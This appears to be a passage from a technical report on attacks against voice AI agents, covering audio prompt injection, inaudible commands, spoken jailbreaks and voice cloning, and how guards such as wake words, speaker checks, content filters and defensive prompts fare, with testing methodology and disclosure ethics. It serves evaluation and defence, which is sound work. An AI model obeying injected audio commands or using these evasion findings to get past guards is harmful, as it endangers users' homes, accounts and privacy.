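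The three alterations had average success rates of 72.8% to 92.6% across three collections of speech. "Unlock the door" worked on 97.7% of recordings in a collection with various English accents and telephone-style audio, and on 85.5% of one-second recordings of single words. "Hey Qwen" worked on only 61% of the one-second recordings.

In principle, the attack should depend less on the language model than AudioHijack does. If the encoder's output looks like that of a spoken command, any language model that receives speech through the same encoder might respond to it. But the researchers tested only Qwen2-Audio, and the transfer they report is from one collection of recordings to another. A commercial product may use a fine-tuned version of the encoder, and its language model may respond differently to an imperfect imitation of the command.

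The closest evidence from a commercial service is the drop in attack success on Voxtral Small, which shares an encoder with Voxtral-Mini, the model used to make the clips. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues tuned the clips to all of Voxtral-Mini, not just its encoder. Testing clips tuned only to an encoder on several products that use it would be more informative.

Evidence on whether attacks transfer between models with different encoders is mixed. *SoundBreak* (2026) studied models that combine sound, video and text. Its best encoder attack succeeded 89% of the time on one set of questions, but attacks made for one encoder disturbed others much less and transferred poorly between models. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, clips made on a small version of Whisper garbled the output of larger and smaller versions, and of two recognisers with different encoders. The method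 changes broader features of the speech and then resynthesises it, which may explain why it depends less on one encoder's details.

### Attacks that need no transfer

A product can be vulnerable even when attacks transfer poorly from open models, because many attacks never use an open model. Anyone with access to the product can test a black-box jailbreak on it directly. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) used persuasive wording and spoken delivery to get commercial models to answer harmful requests. On one set of requests, its success rate against GPT-4o Realtime was 96.33%, compared with 87% for the earlier method AdvWave. The 96.33% rate was measured on the commercial model itself, so it needs no correction for transfer, although an application built on the model may behave differently.

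Attacks that use ordinary speech require even less knowledge of the target. In *BarrierBypass*, Walker, Zhang and colleagues (2023) played plain commands through doors, windows and walls to an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini. With the best voice and enough volume, every command worked up to 2 metres from the barrier. Anyone in the room could have heard the commands, so the researchers mainly considered attacks on empty homes.

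Transfer therefore matters most to an attacker who needs a finely tuned sound that the victim will not recognise as a command. Even that attacker has alternatives, such as the inaudible commands that worked on the Doubao phone without access to its model. An attacker can skip the open model for a jailbreak, or for a command that nobody is around to hear. A company that finds AudioHijack clips fail on its product has learned little about its exposure to these other attacks.

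### How quickly a result ages

Transfer experiments also suggest how long a measured rate will last, because an update can turn a product into a new target for old clips. The kind of update seems to matter more than the number of months since the test. No clip transferred between the DeepSpeech copies, which differed only in their training runs. If a vendor retrained such a recogniser overnight on the same data, the success rate of old clips could therefore fall to zero. Fine-tuning, however, left the models that Nafez and colleagues tested highly vulnerable to garbling.

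A larger language model with the same encoder falls somewhere in between. For example, Voxtral Mini misused a tool in 65% of the chosen trials, and the larger Voxtral Small did so in 41%. If Mistral replaced Mini with Small, the 65% figure would be well out of date, but the old clips would still be dangerous.

Users of a hosted model may not notice when it changes. Both Mistral models in the hosted tests had names ending in "latest", a label that vendors normally move to each new version. A later test under the same name could therefore reach a different model. Chen and colleagues warn that updates may make their results hard to reproduce. Changes outside the model, such as Google's September update to how its speakers handle noisy rooms, can also matter.

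An attack method may still work after old clips made with it stop working. If a vendor publishes the updated model, or one closely related to it, an attacker can use the same method to make new clips, so the failure of old ones is weak evidence that the update fixed anything.

Nafez and colleagues trained recognisers to resist attack clips made on the public versions, which reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. They then simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and trained a similar model on other data. In the Polish and Portuguese tests with three recognisers, clips made on the public versions caused error rates of 17% to 33%, while clips made on the attacker's own model caused rates of 37% to 49%. A company that tested this defence with only its old clips would have seen the lower range.

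## What guards in the application stop

Guards in the application can stop an attack that would work on the model alone. Each guard works against only some attackers, and most guards sometimes block ordinary requests as well.

### Wake words

A wake word mainly protects against audio prompt injection in a room, because sound from a radio or television normally has to open a session before the agent will act on it. It doesn't stop a jailbreak, and it gives no protection once a session is open, as on the Doubao phone.

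Devices sometimes wake by mistake. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), researchers played television shows and other recordings to smart speakers. Two of the accidental triggers involved no speech. A ringing phone in *New Girl* woke a speaker whose wake word was "Amazon", and a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke one whose wake word was "Alexa".

One remedy is a second check after the wake word. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes one that its authors built at Samsung. A language model takes the transcript, the sound and the context as input, and suppresses the response if its confidence that the user did not mean to wake the device is high enough. An improved version also uses descriptions of the conditions in which earlier decisions went wrong. The test used 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant, and human labellers had marked 1,309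 of them as unintended.

| Version and confidence threshold | Unintended activations caught | Genuine requests suppressed, clean audio | Genuine requests suppressed, noisy or otherwise difficult audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 0.85 | 55.3% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Basic, 0.90 | 25.4% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Improved, 0.85 | 43.2% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Improved, 0.90 | 40.7% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

To catch more than half of the unintended activations, the basic version also had to ignore a fifth of the genuine requests made in difficult conditions. The improved version balances the two much better, although its results may look better than they should because the test included some of the errors it had learned from. All of these activations were accidental, and an attacker would write a command to sound like a real request, so the check might catch a smaller share of attacks than of accidents.

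Some assistants also accept follow-up questions without a wake word, relying on a classifier to decide whether speech is meant for the device. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites an earlier classifier with an equal error rate of 5.2% on devices that listen from across a room. At that setting, the classifier accepts 5.2% of background speech and rejects 5.2% of real requests. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used a larger model to train a small one, improving the small model's equal error rate by 26% for requests with a wake word and 19% for follow-ups. These rates, too, describe ordinary background speech.

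### Speaker checks

A speaker check compares a voice with a stored voiceprint of the authorised user. It can stop an impostor on the phone or a command in a stranger's voice, but not a jailbreak by the device's owner. Liu and colleagues consider speaker checks impractical for many voice agents, because passers-by and occasional users have no stored voiceprint.

Voice cloning greatly weakens speaker checks. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a speaker check to accept the wrong person only 0.01% of the time. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. Clones from the three programs passed 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time. The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the researchers trained the tested model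 themselves, so a bank's system might do better or worse. They do not report how often the check rejected the real speaker, which is the main drawback for customers.

A bank could add a detector for synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues tested one that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three programs used to train it. On speech from eight other systems, the rate rose to 24.84%, so a setting that caught three-quarters of the fakes would also reject a quarter of the genuine callers. Background noise 10 decibels below the speech raised the rate for the original three programs from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training with added noise reduced it to 2.55%. New cloning programs are harder to prepare for, because a bank cannot train its detector on a program that does not exist yet.

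### Audio screening

Liu and colleagues designed a guard against hidden commands that overlap with the user's speech. It separates the recording into the user's voice and a second sound, and blocks the request if the second sound is loud enough to matter, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. The guard needs no stored voiceprint because it compares the two sounds with each other.

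The unweighted average success rate across the ten attacks fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. The reduction varied widely between attacks, as these six show.

| Attack | Success rate without the guard | Success rate with the guard | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency sound | 70.6% | 2.3% | 3% |
| Speech disguised as noise | 49.0% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% | 33% |
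| Foreign-language speech | 72.4% | 29.0% | 40% |
| Main ultrasonic attack | 81.6% | 34.0% | 42% |
| Speech at an altered speed | 42.3% | 20.4% | 48% |

The high-frequency and ultrasonic attacks are both meant to be inaudible, but the guard stopped nearly all of the successful attempts with one and left 42% of those with the other. A result for one attack is therefore a poor guide to the next, even within the same family.

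Liu and colleagues measured false alarms by combining ordinary requests with background noise recorded in six places, with 200 requests per place. The guard wrongly flagged none in a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus and 1.5% in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. Other people's conversation has the features the guard is meant to detect, a second speaker and meaningful words, so the guard is least suited to a meeting assistant.

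The guard also relies on the attacker sounding different from the user. Liu and colleagues expect it to be less reliable against a good clone of the user's voice, but they left such adaptive attacks for future work. The guard offers no protection against a jailbreak, where the only voice is the user's.

### Content filters

A content filter looks for forbidden material in what the user says, what the agent says, or both. It mainly addresses jailbreaks. An injected command to send an email may contain no harmful content for the filter to detect.

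OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run on both sides of a conversation with its GPT-Live voice models, introduced in July 2026. During the conversation, the system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. The card doesn't report how many attacks these checks stop. OpenAI's red team, which tried to make the models misbehave, worked without these system-level protections, so its findings apply to the models alone. OpenAI also warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and users persist.

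Developers who build their own agents have to set up some of the filtering themselves. In OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the output filter checks a transcript of the agent's reply, by default every 100 characters. The transcript usually runs ahead of the speech, so the filter can often cut off a bad reply before the user hears it. The input transcript is less dependable. It may arrive after the model has started to answer, and OpenAI calls it "a rough guide" to what the user said.

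LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a filter that checks the input transcript before the model answers but passes the audio to the model unchanged. The filter would miss an audio alteration that influences the model without changing the transcript. *AudioGuard* (2026) reports that harmful sounds other than speech also remain a major blind spot for guards that depend on transcripts.

Filters also add delay, which is more awkward in speech than in text. OpenAI advises developers to make the model wait for the filter when a mistake would be serious, and to run the model and filter at the same time when speed matters more. The vendor Uniphore says in *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents* that it checks user input in parallel with the model to avoid delay.

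### A guard and a prompt on ten models

The ten-model test that Feng and colleagues published in May 2026 measured the benefits and drawbacks of two defences. The first was VoiceShield, a classifier that screens spoken requests and returns a fixed refusal to those it classifies as malicious. The second was a prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A prompt works inside the model, so it is not strictly an application guard, but the application's developer writes it, and OpenAI tells developers to define guardrails there.

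| Request | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without an attack | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Plainly spoken jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play or fiction | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Any of 20 spoken versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Any of 20 edited recordings | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
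| Average success rate | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The average includes the harmful requests made without an attack. Excluding them raises the average to 28.0% with no defence, 19.0% with VoiceShield and 7.7% with the prompt.

VoiceShield cut the average attack success rate by about a third, but its effect varied widely between attacks. If it had cut every rate by the same fraction, the plainly spoken jailbreak would have succeeded 12% of the time and the 20 spoken versions 31%. The measured rates were 0.4% and 44.1%. In the formula *a* × *m* × *g*, the value of *g* therefore depends on the attack that *m* describes, so a single guard factor cannot convert every laboratory rate.

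The number of tries may explain part of the difference. Suppose a guard blocks 80% of clips, and 5 of the 20 versions of a request would work on the unguarded model. If the guard judges each clip independently, the chance that it blocks all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, so the attacker still succeeds on 67% of such requests. The guard may also not cover the full range of voices and speaking styles in the attack, which is the explanation Feng and colleagues offer.

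The prompt stopped more attacks on average, but its effect depended heavily on the model. On Voxtral Small, it raised the success rate for harmful requests placed among harmless ones from 39% to 50%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%. On MiDashengLM, the average attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 10.7%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%. Developers would have to measure both effects on the model their product uses.

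The refusal rates probably overstate how often most users would have harmless requests refused, because many of the harmless requests behind these rates touch on sensitive subjects, such as a story about a character who uses heroin. Requests to set a timer should be refused far less often, but the rates for a health or legal helpline might be closer to those in the table.

Results for jailbreaks do not apply to injections either. The defensive prompt cut the average jailbreak success rate by about three-quarters, but the warning Chen and colleagues put in Voxtral-Mini's prompt had little effect on AudioHijack. Liu and colleagues also found that prompts gave less protection than their audio guard, and suggest that a prompt comes too late because the model has already taken in the mixed sound.

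### Limits on tools and data

Restricting what an agent can do limits the harm from a successful attack. OpenAI says GPT-Live models cannot run code and, at launch, lack broad access to tools except through other models. It plans to review their cybersecurity safeguards before adding tools. Any risk estimate for such a product would also need review at that point, because a new tool can make a previously harmless mistake harmful.

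*Aegis*, by Li and colleagues, tested simulated agents for banking, IT support and logistics with and without direct access to customer records. Agents without direct access could only send queries through an intermediate layer and never saw the records. The table shows the range of success rates across seven models.

| Scenario | Attacker's aim | Direct access | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Use an account without passing the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
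| Privacy leakage | Obtain personal or internal information | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Get more authority than the rules allow, such as a higher credit limit | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Data poisoning | Make the agent accept false information or instructions | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Resource abuse | Occupy the agent with unrelated questions | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

Query-only access stopped every recorded attempt to bypass authentication or obtain private data. It did much less against attacks that exploit the agent's helpfulness, and data poisoning became more frequent on five of the seven models. Resource abuse, such as getting a bank's agent to tell a joke, had the highest rates but is usually the least harmful.

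Some details of the test may have raised the rates. Under the published instructions, the agents were never to refuse help or send customers elsewhere for basic requests, a rule a cautious bank might not adopt. Outside the authentication scenario, the simulated caller already had valid credentials, so those results apply only to a dishonest customer or someone with stolen details.

It is also unclear how the researchers calculated some of the rates. Each model faced 50 conversations per scenario, ten with each of five caller personas, and each conversation was limited to ten turns. But 10.4% of 50 is not a whole number. If each 0% does represent 50 conversations, the true rate for that model could still be as high as 7%. Li and colleagues do not report whether ordinary callers had more trouble with the restricted agents.

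In a smaller test, three people replaced the simulated caller, and the agents had direct access to the records. Authentication bypass succeeded more often on all seven models, by 3.2 to 5.2 percentage points. On GPT-4o, it rose from 10.4% to 14.0%. Results for the other scenarios were mixed. Three callers are too few to establish the size of the difference, but the increase on every model suggests that simulated callers may understate how well people can talk their way past an identity check.

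### Confirmation and the user

A confirmation step protects an innocent user, who can reject an action that someone else requested. It does not stop a jailbreaker or an impostor, because they will approve their own requests.

OpenAI lets developers mark a tool as needing approval. The agent then pauses, and the application can ask the user to accept or reject the call. For some tools, one approval can cover repeated calls for the rest of the session. This spares the user repeated requests, but it would also let a later hostile call to the same tool through without approval. A spoken "yes" is a weaker safeguard than a tap on a screen because it arrives through the same microphone as an attack.

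Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user a spoken question, such as "Did you ask me to execute...?", when their audio guard raises an alarm. They acknowledge that this burdens users. At the meeting-room false-alarm rate, the agent would ask the question for 35 of every 100 ordinary requests, and people who get used to saying yes may stop listening to it. Neither OpenAI nor Liu and colleagues report how often users reject a hostile action when asked.

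The last guard is the user, who may notice what the agent has done in time to stop or reverse it. Volunteers in the phone study rarely noticed the inaudible commands, however, and some actions can't be reversed. A user can turn the heating back down but can't recall a location link that a stranger has already opened.

A user's reaction to an error can at least help prevent later ones. The improved Samsung check is designed to treat a cancelled request, or silence after a reply, as a sign that the device woke by mistake. Patterns from 180 of the basic version's errors corrected 54% of another 180 errors from different sessions. Saraswat and colleagues caution that such reactions are ambiguous, since a user may also be silent because the answer was satisfactory.

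### Attackers who adapt

Model-only success rates may overstate the risk, because a finished product has guards that the test left out. The fall to 0% for two of the *Aegis* scenarios supports this reading, as does VoiceShield's effect on plainly spoken jailbreaks. Products can also respond to a user's behaviour over time, which a test that scores one file at a time doesn't capture. OpenAI says that it monitors GPT-Live for abuse, can make the service worse for repeat offenders and takes action against individual users.

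Success rates measured with guards may instead understate the risk, because the test attacker did not adapt to the guards. The error can be large. The speaker check rejected nearly every wrong voice but accepted more than half of the clones from two of the three cloning programs.

An attacker can adapt to a defence by switching to another known attack. VoiceShield cut the average success rate in the ten-model test by a third, but for an attacker who always used the best method, the rate fell by less than 2 percentage points. The defensive prompt was far more effective against such an attacker, reducing the highest rate to 9.8%. The audio guard from Liu and colleagues reduced the highest rate from 81.6% to 34.0%. A determined attacker may succeed more often than this, since the attacks tested were not designed to get past these particular defences.

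Which reading fits a product depends largely on what its attackers can learn. A caller to a bank hears every refusal and can try another approach, so a rate from fixed recordings is likely to be too low for the guarded agent. The *Aegis* agents ended the call after two failed identity checks, which limits what a caller can learn within one call but not across several. Someone who hides a command in a podcast gets no such feedback from listeners' devices and may not know which guards each listener has, so a fixed-attack test matches this attacker more closely. If the command targets one popular smart speaker, however, the attacker can buy one and practise on it.

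## Testing a deployed voice agent

A tester can buy the same speaker and measure the end-to-end attack success rate without estimating *a*, *m* and *g* separately. Each trial takes far longer than sending a file to a model, so the tester can run only a limited number and has to choose them carefully.

### Setting up the test

Testing starts with the threat model because it determines what counts as one attempt. Suppose an attacker can get a clip onto a radio programme and wants the smart speaker in a listener's kitchen to unlock the front door. The attacker can practise on an identical speaker but cannot hear the kitchen. The test should play the clip from a radio, at a volume a listener would choose, with a person present. If the station will broadcast the clip three times, one attempt consists of three plays and succeeds if any of them unlocks the door.

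The tester then records the hardware model, software versions, region, language and date to identify the product version, and leaves every setting at its default. The vendor may still update a hosted model during the test. Repeating a few ordinary commands at the start and end of each day can reveal an update. If it does, the tester should report separate rates for the periods before and after the update.

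The test action should be harmless but subject to the same safeguards as the harmful one. Testers can use a smart lock mounted on a board in place of a front door, and a small payment between two test accounts in place of a theft. Switching on a lamp would be a poor substitute for unlocking a door, because a product may require confirmation to open a lock but not to turn on a light.

The choice of equipment also affects the result. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a useful range, with three loudspeakers (about $50, $90 and $300) each paired with three phones (about $310 to $900). The researchers worked in one soundproof studio and simplified distance and angle, so a product test would need to add several rooms and positions. It should also vary the positions of the attacker's loudspeaker and the user independently.

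The tester should measure the attack's sound level at both the device and the user's position, and try more than one volume, because a louder attack is not always stronger. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, found that their attack did badly when the microphone was closest to the loudspeaker, because the sound overloaded the microphone and distorted the signal.

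Tests should include the background noise present when people normally use the product. The in-car recordings in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* were made in a parked SUV with the engine off and the windows closed, so they are a poor guide to attacks on an assistant that people use while driving.

Testers need to keep the wording, volume and start time of the user's speech the same across trials. In 22,000 runs on mixed recordings, Liu and colleagues found that attack success held steady or rose as the injection covered more of the user's speech. But when the injection covered more than 75% of the speech, agents often completed the user's own request less than 20% of the time. Playing recorded users through a separate loudspeaker makes trials easy to repeat, although testing whether people notice the attack requires live users.

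### Scoring completed actions

A trial counts as a success only if the action happens. The tester should check the lock or the account balance, because an agent can announce an action it didn't carry out. It also helps to log how far each failed attempt got: whether a session opened, whether the agent issued a tool call and whether it asked for confirmation.

Chen and colleagues used a simple version of this for tool calls, multiplying the share of trials in which the model called the tool, the share of those calls with valid syntax, and the share of valid calls that ran with the right details. For the calendar attack on Voxtral-Mini, the result was 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96, or 59%. Nearly all the loss came from trials in which the model never called the tool, which could not be determined from the final figure alone.

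Test results need a separate category for clips that get no response. When Jin and colleagues played clips to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, some clips made with rival methods got no response, mostly because they were too noisy for the assistant to recognise.

### Controls

The tester should run three controls in the same room, at the same positions and in random order with the attacks.

| Control | What the tester plays | What it rules out |
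|---|---|---|
| No attack | The user's request with ordinary background noise | A device that cannot hear the user, or that sometimes performs the target action by mistake |
| Random noise | Noise with the same level and mix of frequencies as the attack, from the same loudspeaker | An effect of loudness or disruption, with no hidden instruction needed |
| Plain speech | The attacker's instruction, spoken clearly from the same loudspeaker at the same level | A guard, missing tool or faulty set-up that would stop the instruction in any form |

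Random noise matters most when the attacker wants the agent to refuse a request or claim that it heard nothing, since any loud sound might cause that. It matters less when the goal is a payment to a particular person, which noise is very unlikely to produce by chance.

These hypothetical results, each out of 40 trials, show how the controls change the meaning of an attack's score.

| Attack | No attack | Random noise | Plain speech | Likely explanation |
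|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 36 | The hidden instruction works, though less often than plain speech |
| 12 | 0 | 11 | 36 | Noise alone could account for the result |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | The disguised attack fails, but anyone can give the command aloud |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A guard blocks the instruction, or the set-up is faulty |

The device's owner can speak the same command to separate the two explanations in the last row. If it works for the owner, a speaker check is probably stopping the other voice. If it also fails, the tester should look for a disabled tool or a microphone problem before calling the product safe.

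Trials can also affect one another. An agent that remembers the last conversation may treat a repeated command differently, so each trial should start in a new session. Vendors may also restrict accounts that appear abusive, which could make later attacks fail even though they might work for a first-time attacker. Using several test accounts, with the vendor's agreement, reduces this problem.

### How many trials

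A test with no successes does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and a presentation published by NIST (2015), the US standards institute, lists papers on it going back to 1981.

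| Independent trials, all unsuccessful | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits put the whole 5% error probability on one side. The two-sided intervals used earlier put 2.5% on each side, which would raise the upper limit for 60 trials to 6%.

Sixty recordings rarely amount to 60 independent trials, because testers reuse clips, speakers and rooms. Kaur gives the standard correction. If *n* recordings come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of trials is

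*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The correlation is 0 if plays within a group are no more alike than plays from different groups, and 1 if every play in a group has the same outcome. For 60 recordings in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 2, so the recordings provide as much information as 30 independent trials. If none succeeded, the highest plausible rate is about 10%, instead of the 5% for 60 independent trials. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 600 recordings in 200 groups of three.

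Jin and colleagues used ten clips per attack method and played each one three times. If results from the same clip had a correlation of 0.5, those 30 plays would count as 15 independent trials. Chen and colleagues ran 13,000 trials on 13 models but used only 130 clips, each with 100 user instructions. Their trials would count as about 1,200 independent trials at a correlation of 0.1, and about 260 at 0.5.

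Playing an attack more times in the same few rooms soon adds little information. With 100 trials in each of three rooms and a correlation of 0.1 within a room, the 300 trials give about as much information as 28 independent ones. More trials in those rooms could never raise that number above 30, because its limit is the number of rooms divided by the correlation. Spreading the 300 trials over 30 rooms, with ten in each, would raise it to about 158.

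Kaur warns that using the effective number in a formula for independent trials is only a rough approximation. When no attack succeeds, all the outcomes are identical, so the tester cannot estimate the correlation from them. The tester then has to borrow a value from earlier tests or show the limit for several values.

When some trials do succeed, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the variation between groups of trials to calculate the uncertainty. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this method. With 11 to 20 groups, statistical tests designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Three rooms are far too few groups, so the report of a three-room test should give the result for each room separately.

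### Simulated rooms and real ones

A simulation can cover thousands of rooms in the time it takes to set up a few real ones. The table compares simulated and real-room results from four studies.

| What the researchers measured | Simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate for ordinary speech, 15 recognisers (Saini and colleagues) | 27.7% | 29.0% |
| Hidden phrase transcribed exactly (*An Integrated Algorithm*) | 86% | 0% |
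| Hidden phrase transcribed exactly (Protopopov) | 100%, by design | 0–40% |
| Equal error rate of a detector for replayed speech (Neri and Virtanen) | 8–14% | 19–62% |

Ordinary speech gives the closest match. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded people reading in an echo-free chamber, then added an office's acoustics to the recordings using either measured or simulated impulse responses. Word error rates under the two methods differed by 1.7 percentage points on average, but by as much as 12.7 for less robust recognisers. The researchers measured only one office and did not play the sentences aloud there, so the result shows that simulation can replace measured acoustics, but not that it can replace a test of a whole product.

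Finely tuned attacks did far worse in real rooms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* describes clips that researchers prepared using simulated rooms so that a recogniser would transcribe them as "Please open the door". In a real office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone, none of the clips produced the exact phrase. When the researchers adjusted the simulation to match the office's probable reverberation time, the success rate rose to 8.4%. Two of the 50 clips worked in all ten plays, accounting for nearly half of the successes.

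Protopopov adjusted audio clips until they produced the target phrase in all of more than 700 simulated rooms, yet even the best clip failed in most real playbacks. An attack can therefore fit the simulated rooms too closely to work reliably in real ones. The simulation may also leave out part of the sound's path, such as the particular loudspeaker and microphone.

Simulation can mislead testers about guards too. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection*, trained a guard to distinguish live speech from a recording played through a loudspeaker, using only simulated rooms. In a quiet real room with widely varying positions, the guard's equal error rate was no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect it failed because every simulated talker stood within 10 degrees of the front.

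The type of simulator also matters. In *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) scored three audio-processing methods with measured and simulated acoustics from two rooms. Scores from a simulator that solves the equations for sound waves correlated with scores from the measured acoustics at 0.73 to 0.92. Scores from ray tracing in the free package Pyroomacoustics correlated at 0.10 to 0.56.

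The researchers and seven of the eight people behind *FFASR* work for Treble Technologies, which sells the wave-based simulator. However, Treble's own ray-based method also did worse than its wave-based one, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, so vendor bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *A study on more realistic room simulation for far-field keyword spotting* (2020) provides further evidence from a wake-word test, in which a common ray-based method performed 55.1% worse on average, in relative terms, than measured impulse responses.

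Protopopov used Pyroomacoustics, as did Neri and Virtanen, so a better simulator might narrow the gaps they found. But none of these studies tested a hidden command with the wave-based simulator, and that simulator would still leave out the product's own processing and safeguards. *FFASR*, for example, uses a single audio channel, so it cannot measure the effect of beamforming. Szurley and Kolter expected beamforming and noise reduction in home devices to severely weaken their attack.

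Testers can therefore use a simulation to choose which distances, noise levels and positions to test physically, and to find places where the device would not pick up even a plain command. They still need to play a finely tuned attack aloud in a room to measure how often it works there, and they need the complete product to measure an end-to-end success rate.

### A staged test

Testing in three stages can combine the speed of simulation with the realism of playback. Cullen and colleagues likewise paired a fast simulator with real-world tests. The sizes below are examples.

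| Stage | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 4,000 combinations of room, distance, angle and noise | Sort conditions into those that favour the attack and those that do not |
| Physical playback | 40 conditions across at least ten real rooms, half from each group | Check the sorting and measure how often the attack survives playback |
| Full product | 60 attempts with different clips, plus controls | Count completed actions with every default guard on |

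Half of the playback conditions come from the group that looked unfavourable to the attack in simulation, because the simulation may be wrong about that group. The tester then has to weight each group's success rate by how common its conditions are in real use. If favourable conditions make up 10% of use, and the attack works 40% of the time in those conditions and 2% of the time in the others, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 5.8%. A simple average of the two groups would give 21%.

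Attempts on the full product should follow the same weighting if the aim is a rate for ordinary use. A tester who runs them only in favourable conditions gets a rate for those conditions alone, which may still be what a vendor needs to decide whether to fix a weakness. If the tester has time for only ten attempts, one opened lock proves that the attack is possible, but if all ten fail, a success rate as high as 26% is still plausible.

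### Common faults

Many tests described as physical or realistic leave out part of the product or its surroundings. The methods section often reveals this.

| Fault | How it shows | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings fed back as files | A microphone makes the recording, but a model on a separate computer receives it | Rate too high, because the product's guards are missing |
| Silent user | The report gives no wording, level or timing for the user's speech | Rate usually too high, because nothing competes with the attack |
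| One room | Hundreds of plays share one floor plan | Uncertainty understated; rate may be too high or too low elsewhere |
| Guards switched off | The report mentions disabled processing or a session that is already open | Rate too high for the product as sold |
| Unreported failures | The rate covers only clips that worked earlier, or the trial count is missing | Rate usually too high |
| Simulation presented as playback | The report names a room model but no loudspeaker | Rate unreliable, and often too high for finely tuned attacks |

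Protopopov and *An Integrated Algorithm* both fed recordings back to a model. This is reasonable in research on a speech recogniser, but it is a mistake to treat the result as an attack success rate for a product.

A success rate can also leave out attacks that failed before any audio was played. In *An Integrated Algorithm*, the 86% success rate in simulated rooms covers only clips that the researchers managed to create. They succeeded for nearly every recording with the short phrase about the door, but for only 48% of recordings with the longest phrase. They report both the creation and attack success rates, so a reader can combine them. Readers can't make this correction for the over-the-air test of panicked speech, which lacks full trial counts.

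Descriptions of simulated tests can be easy to misread. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on speaker recognition, and its abstract describes a "simulated over-the-air evaluation". The paper's list of contributions says that the altered voices remain effective when played over the air, without mentioning simulation. Someone who read only the list could easily assume that the voices were played through a loudspeaker in a room.

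### Consent, bystanders and disclosure

People who act as users should consent before the test, but they will listen unusually carefully if they know when an attack is coming. In the phone study by Liu and colleagues, which an ethics committee approved, the volunteers gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. Neither they nor the staff running the sessions knew when an attack would play or what form it would take. The researchers used harmless commands, collected no information that could identify the volunteers and kept all sounds within safe limits. These limits are especially important for ultrasound, because people cannot hear it and so will not know to move away if it is too loud.

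Testing a voice agent in a public place such as a café can affect people who have not agreed to take part. The test microphone may record their conversations, and an attack may set off their phones. Testing in a closed room, with background noise played through a loudspeaker, avoids most of these problems. The tester should also switch off other voice devices within range and use accounts that contain no real contacts, messages or money. Laws on recording conversations vary by place, so anyone who still needs to test in public should check them first.

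*Beyond Waveform Robustness* advises against targeting production services without authorisation. Owning a smart speaker does not authorise a tester to attack the servers behind it. A vendor that agrees to a test can also supply logs that show where each attempt stopped.

Before publishing a working attack, the tester should report it to the vendor with the product version, test conditions and control results so that the vendor can reproduce it. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen before publication, but do not claim that either vendor confirmed or fixed the problem. They also removed ready-to-use attack scripts and deployment settings from the materials they released. If a vendor announces a fix, the tester should repeat the test with both the old clips and new ones made for the updated product.

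## From a success rate to expected harm

To turn an end-to-end success rate into a risk, an assessor also needs to know how often people attack, how many devices each attack reaches and how bad the result is. Over a year,

expected harm = *A* × *D* × *p* × *L*

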